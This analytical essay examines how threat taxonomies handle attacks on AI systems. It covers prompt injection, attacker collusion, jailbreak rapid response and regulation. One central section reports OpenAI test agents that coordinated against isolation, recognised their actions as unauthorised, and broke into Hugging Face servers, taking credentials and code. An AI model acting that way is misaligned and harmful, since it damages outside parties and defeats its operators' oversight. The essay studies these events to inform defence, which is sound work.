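The mail assistant is a deputy of the same kind. A stranger has no permission to read the mailbox, but the assistant does, and a planted message gets the assistant to use that permission for the stranger's benefit. STRIDE covers this under elevation of privilege. Shirey's 2000 glossary, in an extract published by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also covers it under the threat action "misuse", which means causing part of a system to do something that harms the system's security.

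Property, asset and actor are therefore all old, but it is less clear whether the access path is. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who never uses the recruiter's language model but hides text in a CV telling it to approve the CV. A taxonomy that covered only people who train a model and people who query it would have no obvious place for him. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks deals with this by listing control over outside material as a separate capability. A taxonomy that already covered whoever writes the text a system reads would need no change.

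### What was new about prompt injection

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument by David C, one of its technical directors, that it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as a variety of SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a separation between them. With a parameterised query, they fix the command in advance and supply the user's text separately, so the engine can never run that text as a command.

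A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's message as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the outside text or train the model to give it less weight, but according to David C these measures only impose a distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a technology that doesn't make one. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could redesign his compiler, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection.

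David C presents this as an argument from how current models work, not as a proof. Designs such as CaMeL also enforce a separation outside the model, though false information can still get through.

Prompt injection was therefore a new vulnerability that posed an old threat. Its category in STRIDE needed no revision, but the remedy that engineers associated with "injection" no longer worked. David C reports that many colleagues with experience in web security misunderstand the problem because it resembles one they know how to fix. People who use taxonomies usually attach a recommended control to each category, so a correct classification can do some harm here by leading them to the old remedy. The four questions wouldn't reveal this because they concern threats, so a company should separately check whether the control for each category still works.

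David C's advice is close to Hardy's. When a model processes text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, the mail assistant could do only what the company would let a stranger do directly while it reads that stranger's message. The rule covers techniques that nobody has published, but it would rule out much of what people buy such assistants for. He accepts this, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

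He also expects the history of SQL injection to repeat itself if developers ignore the problem. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

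According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes between 11 and 13 July. They obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

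None of these outcomes needs a new category of harm. Shirey's 2000 glossary includes "misappropriation", the unauthorised control of a system resource, and STRIDE includes elevation of privilege and information disclosure. The assets were servers, passwords and source code, and the attacks reached them over the internet by exploiting software weaknesses and using credentials that users had exposed. OpenAI concludes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and still recommends limited privileges, separated systems and strong authentication.

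OpenAI calls this the first known case in which the actor was an automated group of agents taking offensive action without authorisation. NIST's 2012 risk guide sorts threat sources into four types, which West Virginia University's *Taxonomy of Threat Sources* reproduces.

| Source | What it includes | Do OpenAI's agents fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations and states that seek to exploit a victim's dependence on computers | They behaved like this, but they are none of the things listed |
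| Accidental | People who make mistakes in their everyday work | No, though people's mistakes gave them the opportunity |
| Structural | Equipment, software or environmental controls that fail | Only if doing a task by forbidden means counts as a software failure |
| Environmental | Natural disasters and failures of outside infrastructure | No |

Under NIST's guide, analysts assess adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, but assess structural failures, such as worn-out disks, only by the range of their effects. Agents that search for weaknesses and change course when something blocks them call for the first kind of assessment. An analyst could class the agents as structural sources, since they are software and did something their owner didn't want, but would then not assess their capability, intent or targeting, which matter most here.

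At least one list, OWASP's December 2025 Top 10 for AI agents, already included the agent itself as a threat. Its entry for "rogue agents" covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. The list appeared seven months before the intrusion, so the entry is better evidence of foresight than a heading added afterwards. But the general problem was already known, and OpenAI itself had written about models that earn rewards in unintended ways a decade earlier.

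### Did the agents attack Hugging Face?

An attack, as defined so far, is deliberate. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had not been explicitly hacking and might not even have regarded what they did as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

A month later, METR had much better evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. It found that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. OpenAI quotes one agent that reasoned that the activity was "arguably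 unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

Carreira's remark and METR's finding are compatible, because an intruder can deliberately get past a company's security without wanting to damage anything. Shirey's definition of an attack requires intent but not malice. He writes "entity" rather than "person", and elsewhere in the glossary he counts automated processes among a system's entities. The definition could therefore cover an AI agent, although the writers of such glossaries plainly had humans in mind. The entry that InterPARES Trust quotes gives a cracker and a criminal organisation as examples of an "intelligent entity".

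A reader who thinks only beings with minds can intend anything may prefer to call the event an incident rather than an attack, but Hugging Face's losses are the same either way. METR's interpretation is also limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, OpenAI chose the period they examined, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

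The agents' goals would have been hard for Hugging Face to anticipate. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. On either account, they were not targeting Hugging Face for its own sake, so an analyst there who had listed competitors, criminals and hostile states as threats would have missed them.

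Facts about the agents' situation were more informative than any grudge. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that could use more reasoning effort were more likely to join the discussion. An entry for AI agents in a table of threat sources might therefore record what an agent can reach, how long it will keep trying, and whether its task is possible.

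OpenAI had considered that its agents might cause harm. Its controls addressed unauthorised network connections, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. The technical report doesn't list agents organising among themselves as one of those risks.

### Several adversaries at once

All four questions are about attacks by a single actor. If several actors cooperate, the assessment can be badly wrong even when the answer to every question is no.

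Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on machine-learning models in *SoK* and found no earlier survey that dealt systematically with collusion, which they define as explicit coordination in which adversaries use the outcome of one attack to improve another. In their example, an attacker trying to evade a model sends it many queries, keeps the one input that works, and usually discards the rest of the answers. Another attacker, trying to copy the model, needs such answers and could buy them or share the cost.

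Collusion can also link training and inference. Whoever corrupts the training data can make a model memorise particular records more strongly, which helps another person with membership inference. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider has a 2% chance of finding out from the mail assistant's answers that a certain letter was in its training data. A contractor who labels training messages gains nothing from this himself, but he can raise the outsider's chance to 30%. An analyst who assesses the two separately will put the risk at 2%. If there is one chance in ten that they work together, it is

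0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

The taxonomy already has both people, both access paths and the property they threaten. The analyst's mistake was to assume that they act independently.

Listing every combination of attacks soon becomes impractical. Duddu and colleagues consider one kind of training-stage attack and seven at inference, which gives 7 pairs across the two stages and 42 ordered pairs of different attacks at inference. They instead record what each attack changes and what it depends on, then look for matches. Model extraction, for instance, produces a copy of the model, which helps anyone preparing an evasion attack. They used this method to suggest combinations that nobody had studied and confirmed five of them in experiments.

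This is encouraging evidence for working from structure, because the method came before the attacks. It shows that the five combinations are feasible but doesn't show that anyone uses them. Duddu and colleagues argue by analogy with other crimes, such as the sale of stolen data to identity thieves.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in a similar way, although their target wasn't a model. METR reports that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. The agents often didn't look after themselves, contrary to the assumption in most threat models.

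### Starting from losses

Some harms occur without an attacker. Duddu and colleagues note that this is true of discriminatory behaviour, in which a model works less well for some groups of people than for others, but they fit it into their framework by assuming an attacker who measures it. That assumption works for studying collusion, but it would be an odd starting point for a company checking whether its assistant ignores letters written in poor English.

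Broader risk taxonomies have always allowed for such cases. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published a taxonomy of operational cyber security risks, SEI (2010), with thirteen subclasses. One is deliberate action by people. The others include inadvertent actions, inaction, software failures, badly designed processes and dependence on outside services.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, goes further because it can begin without assuming an adversary. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for accidents in aircraft, industrial plants and similar systems. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, which might look like this for the mail assistant.

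1. Define the losses that matter and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them. One loss is that private mail reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. The corresponding hazard is that the assistant can send a message containing private mail to an unapproved address.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to what, and what information comes back. The manager instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the mail server, and the manager sees a log of sent messages.
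3. Look for unsafe control actions. An order can be unsafe because somebody gives it, because nobody gives it when it is needed, because it comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The assistant might send mail to a stranger because of a planted instruction, an outdated address book or a misunderstanding of what the manager wanted.

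Only one of the three causes in the last step is an attack, but requiring approval for unusual messages would help with all three.

We can ask the same questions about the Hugging Face intrusion without settling what the agents intended. The loss is damage to another company's systems, and the missing control action is an order to stop, which came only after the intrusion was over. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI later took a compromised service offline and tightened its controls, but its incident leaders did not understand what the messages meant when it resumed the tests on 7 July.

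STPA would direct attention to the missing feedback. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the messages in late May, but the people who decided whether testing should continue didn't learn why they mattered. This gap is easy to see in hindsight, and an STPA analysis in June might not have found it.

An STPA analysis can also go out of date, because all of it depends on the losses people list at the start. If a laboratory lists only harm to its own data, customers and services, no later step will cover the damage its agents could do to a stranger's servers, however carefully the team completes those steps.

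## When is a list of known attacks the better tool?

A list of known attacks is the better tool when attackers mostly reuse known techniques and the defender can tolerate losing to the first few who try something new. Both conditions hold for much of everyday computer crime. Records of real attacks on AI systems are still too sparse to show how often they hold there.

### Retesting and budgets

Suppose the company replaces the language model in its mail assistant. Its engineers have kept forty messages with planted instructions from their logs, all of which the old model ignored. They send these messages to the new model, and it follows the instructions in three. Within minutes, they know that the change has made the assistant less safe, and they have three examples to work on. The test also takes almost no effort to repeat. If they had instead asked people to think about information disclosure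 before and after the change, they could not have known whether a difference in the answers came from the model or from the people. A perfect score on the test would be weaker evidence than a failure, since an attacker can always write a new message.

Managers have a different problem, which is that a category doesn't show which threat is likely. "Information disclosure" covers the threat that an outsider obtains private mail and the threat that an outsider finds out whether a particular letter was in the assistant's training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that either would cost the company $50,000, and that an insurer has last year's records for 200 similar companies. Twelve of them lost private mail, and none had a known case of the other kind. The expected annual losses are

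12/200 × $50,000 = $3,000 for private mail, and

0/200 × $50,000 = $0 for the training data.

Zero cases don't prove that the probability is zero. If it were 1.5% a year, the chance of seeing no case among 200 companies would still be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A cautious manager might therefore use 1.5%, which gives an expected loss of $750. A control that costs $1,000 a year and halves the risk would save $1,500 if it protected the mail but only $375 if it protected the training data, so the company should buy it for the mail.

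Both threats fall under the same STRIDE heading, so nobody could get this answer from STRIDE alone. The insurer's records are also flawed, because companies are more likely to notice stolen mail than membership inference, which may look like ordinary use of the assistant. The calculation also assumes that next year will resemble last year, but attackers can change their habits quickly.

### Before and after a vulnerability becomes public

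In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) measured one such change. A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability before the public knows about it. They used records from 11 million computers running antivirus software from Symantec, where Bilge worked. They identified malicious files that exploited vulnerabilities since made public, then looked up when customers had first downloaded each file. A download before the vulnerability was disclosed indicated a zero-day attack.

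A study of 11 million computers found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before they were disclosed, between 2008 and 2011. Eleven of these had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, the attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers during that time.

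After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Criminals can repackage one malicious file many times, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase. They think it more likely that criminals were adding proven exploits to other malicious programs. Of the vulnerabilities attacked only after disclosure, 42% had exploits in circulation within 30 days.

This is good evidence for keeping lists. An antivirus signature written on the day of disclosure would have come about ten months too late for a small number of victims, but in time for the much larger wave of attacks that followed. One exception was the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 of the computers over more than two months before anyone detected it.

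However, the figures probably overstate the value of lists, because they could not include attacks that nobody ever discovered. Disclosure may also have caused some of the later wave, since criminals can learn where to look from a public entry, just as defenders can learn what to fix. Bilge and Dumitras recommend a defence that doesn't depend on a list of attacks. It scores each file partly by how common it is, so a program that almost nobody else has looks suspicious even if no analyst has examined it.

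### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Attackers on machine-learning systems also seem to prefer easy and familiar methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. The team looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients.

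Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which looks for fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

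This sample is biased because it contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who used gradients successfully might have made the detector confidently wrong, and that page would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Their argument about cost is stronger. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers who count queries would call the winning team's attack more efficient, but a criminal who values his time might well prefer the third-place team's. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models at four leading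 security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

Real systems also make elaborate attacks on a single model less rewarding. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, each of which combined machine learning with other methods, and the first layers were meant to block attacks at scale. A spammer had to get past all four, possibly without learning which one had stopped an attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. This is consistent with the tests in which adaptive attackers broke nearly every defence tuned to known attacks, since a defence can stop most current attackers and still fail against one who studies it.

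The cost argument may not last, though. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part of such an attack is the engineering, not the mathematics. AI agents can now do much of that engineering. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used familiar means, but several hundred agents can try far more possibilities than a small gang. If trying a new attack takes little effort, attackers have less reason to reuse old ones.

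### How much access attackers have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do to their systems. They compared the answers with researchers' threat models for six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference (working out a sensitive property of the training data). The conditions for all six existed somewhere in the sample, but researchers usually assumed more access than an outsider would have.

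In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that much of their training data from public sources, where a stranger could tamper with it. Outsiders had the access needed for evasion with full knowledge of the model in only 4.1% of cases, and for evasion without that knowledge in 34.6%.

Attackers could usually send either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 37% of respondents allowed none, roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. The attacks in eight of 11 evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, so the research is more relevant than that figure suggests. Grosse and colleagues note that about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries.

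These results support realistic lists, but they also show why a company should ask what outsiders can access before it consults one. A quarter of respondents said that outsiders could not reach their training data, inputs, outputs or model parameters. For them, four yes-or-no questions about that access would rule out more published attacks than months of testing, provided the answers were right. Some answers may be wrong, because practitioners can only report the routes they know about. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders any less access, so protection against attacks apparently did not determine how much access they gave.

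The survey ran from April to July 2023, and the team did not want participants who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it gives little indication of how exposed a mail assistant would be. It also measured opportunities for attack, which may exist for years before anybody uses them.

### The incident record in 2025 and 2026

More recent work hasn't overturned the claim about gradients or added much support for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It cites the work of Apruzzese and colleagues as evidence, so it should not count as a second, independent search.

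Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, searched 89 attack scenarios for threats that ATLAS lacked. Only 15 came from ATLAS, while 60 came from the AI Incident Database. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a similar check, in which 18 of the reported threats matched tactics or techniques in ATLAS or ATT&CK. Twelve real attacks were missing from ATLAS's case studies.

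One of the incidents was Tek Fog, an app for manipulating political debate in India. Its operators created accounts, took over inactive WhatsApp accounts, possibly used a ready-made language model to write messages, and collected personal information. All four techniques were already in the catalogues, so an analyst with the list could have recognised them, even though ATLAS had no record of anyone combining them for this purpose.

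None of this gives a manager the frequencies that the invented insurer supplied. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Most entries have only basic details, and contributors are inconsistent about filling in fields such as the attacker's intent. The database also includes accidents, and it depends on somebody noticing an event and reporting it. A rising count could therefore mean more attacks, more AI systems or more volunteers.

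### Rapid response to jailbreaks

A list of attacks can also protect against attacks that aren't on it, if a defender treats the entries as examples rather than an exact description of what to block. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on jailbreaks. It assumed that a developer can't stop every new jailbreak but can recognise a successful one afterwards.

1. The developer records one or more successful examples of a jailbreak strategy, such as writing a forbidden request in code or leading up to it over several messages.
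2. A language model writes many variations on each example, aimed at different forbidden topics. The researchers call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The developer uses the variations, together with harmless messages, to retrain a filter that reads each request before the main model does.

Researchers tested six attack strategies against three language models. After a filter had learned from one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Attacks using modified strategies the filter had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than before.

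Most of the benefit came from the variations. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% of the time with the full set. Peng and colleagues also tested a more literal list, made up of text patterns that a language model wrote for a program to block. The patterns worked well against attacks of the same kind, but they lost much more of their effect against modified attacks than the retrained filter did. In terms of the durability argument, retraining the filter extended the list *L* some way into the class *C*, with no guarantee of how far.

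The researchers chose the modified attacks in advance, so nobody in the experiment studied the new filter to find a way around it. They warn that attackers who know about the method may be able to exploit its weaknesses. Adaptive attacks have since beaten other detectors, which is a good reason not to expect 93.6% protection against a determined attacker.

Rapid response also accepts that some attacks will succeed before the filter changes. A rough estimate of the cost is

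successes per day × days until the response × harm per success.

If two attacks succeed each day and each costs $100, a response after three days limits the loss to $600. If nobody noticed for 312 days, the average in Bilge and Dumitras's data, the loss would be $62,400. The company could absorb the smaller loss. But if one successful attack could cause a disaster, even a response the same afternoon would be too late. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate by itself where a single harmful output can directly cause substantial harm.

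### Threat intelligence for AI

A company can respond sooner if it hears about attacks on others. Threat intelligence means collecting and sharing information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which analysts call indicators of compromise. Krawczyk and colleagues, from the telecommunications company Orange's research arm in Poland, reviewed what records of this information would need to contain for AI systems. The last column below shows how an entry could lose its value.

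| What to record | Use for the company | What would make the entry obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a malicious model file | Reject an identical download | Any change to the file |
| Repository or network address | Block a known source | A move to a new account or server |
| Suspicious model weights or patterns in training data | Recognise an altered copy | A different way of tampering |
| Attackers' techniques, as in ATLAS | Decide what to monitor and test | A new technique |

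A hash is a short code calculated from a file. With an ordinary hash, even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code, but similarity hashing gives similar files similar codes. A program can compare two codes by counting the positions at which they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 have a Hamming distance of one. If the company rejects every model whose code is close enough to that of a known malicious model, it may catch altered copies that nobody has listed.

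The company has to decide how similar a model must be to a known malicious one to count as a match. A strict limit misses altered copies, while a loose one could flag a harmless model derived from the same popular original as a malicious one. Krawczyk and colleagues discuss several ways to calculate similarity, mostly borrowed from malware research, but leave testing indicators designed for AI to future work.

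There isn't much to put in such a system yet. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, listed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. Krawczyk and colleagues also cite the security company HiddenLayer, which rated public collections of prompt injections and advised against using five of them. One of the five has 602,000 examples but no labels to show which are attacks.

A list becomes more useful if each entry also names the harm. Kiribuchi and colleagues link each of their eleven attack types to effects such as information leakage or exhausted resources, and to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A team that hears of a new technique can then see which of its existing threats to reassess.

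### Rules that name techniques and rules that name harms

Legislators face a similar choice. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance". Technical measures must also deal, "where appropriate", with data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. The article combines a required outcome with a list, although some entries are broad categories.

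Companies don't have to comply with it yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An ordinary mail assistant would probably not be high-risk.

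The named attacks give a company some certainty about what an inspector will ask for. The company can show how it checks its training data and which altered inputs it has tried, and its competitors can expect to be asked for the same. But a sponge attack fits none of the named attacks well, because it uses up a model's computing time without poisoning the model, causing a mistake or revealing anything. The general duty to protect a system's performance, which is defined by outcome, arguably covers it.

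The phrase "where appropriate" keeps the list from imposing pointless work, and Grosse and colleagues consider it crucial because access differs so much between systems. A company whose model no outsider can query may have little reason to pay for defences against outsiders' adversarial examples. But to justify leaving those defences out, it needs an analysis of who can access what, which the list can't provide.

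AI developers mostly set the thresholds in their safety frameworks by possible harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches a higher level if it could make existing routes to such harm much easier or open new ones. OpenAI doesn't have to amend this rule when somebody invents a new technique.

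The drawback is that it is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators have to judge whether a model could contribute to a disaster that has never happened, and they can test only some of the ways it might. Two competent teams could reach different answers, and the developer decides which to accept. A threshold this high also excludes most ordinary losses. The theft of one company's mail would fall far below it, but "confidentiality attacks" in Article 15(5) could cover the theft if the system were high-risk.
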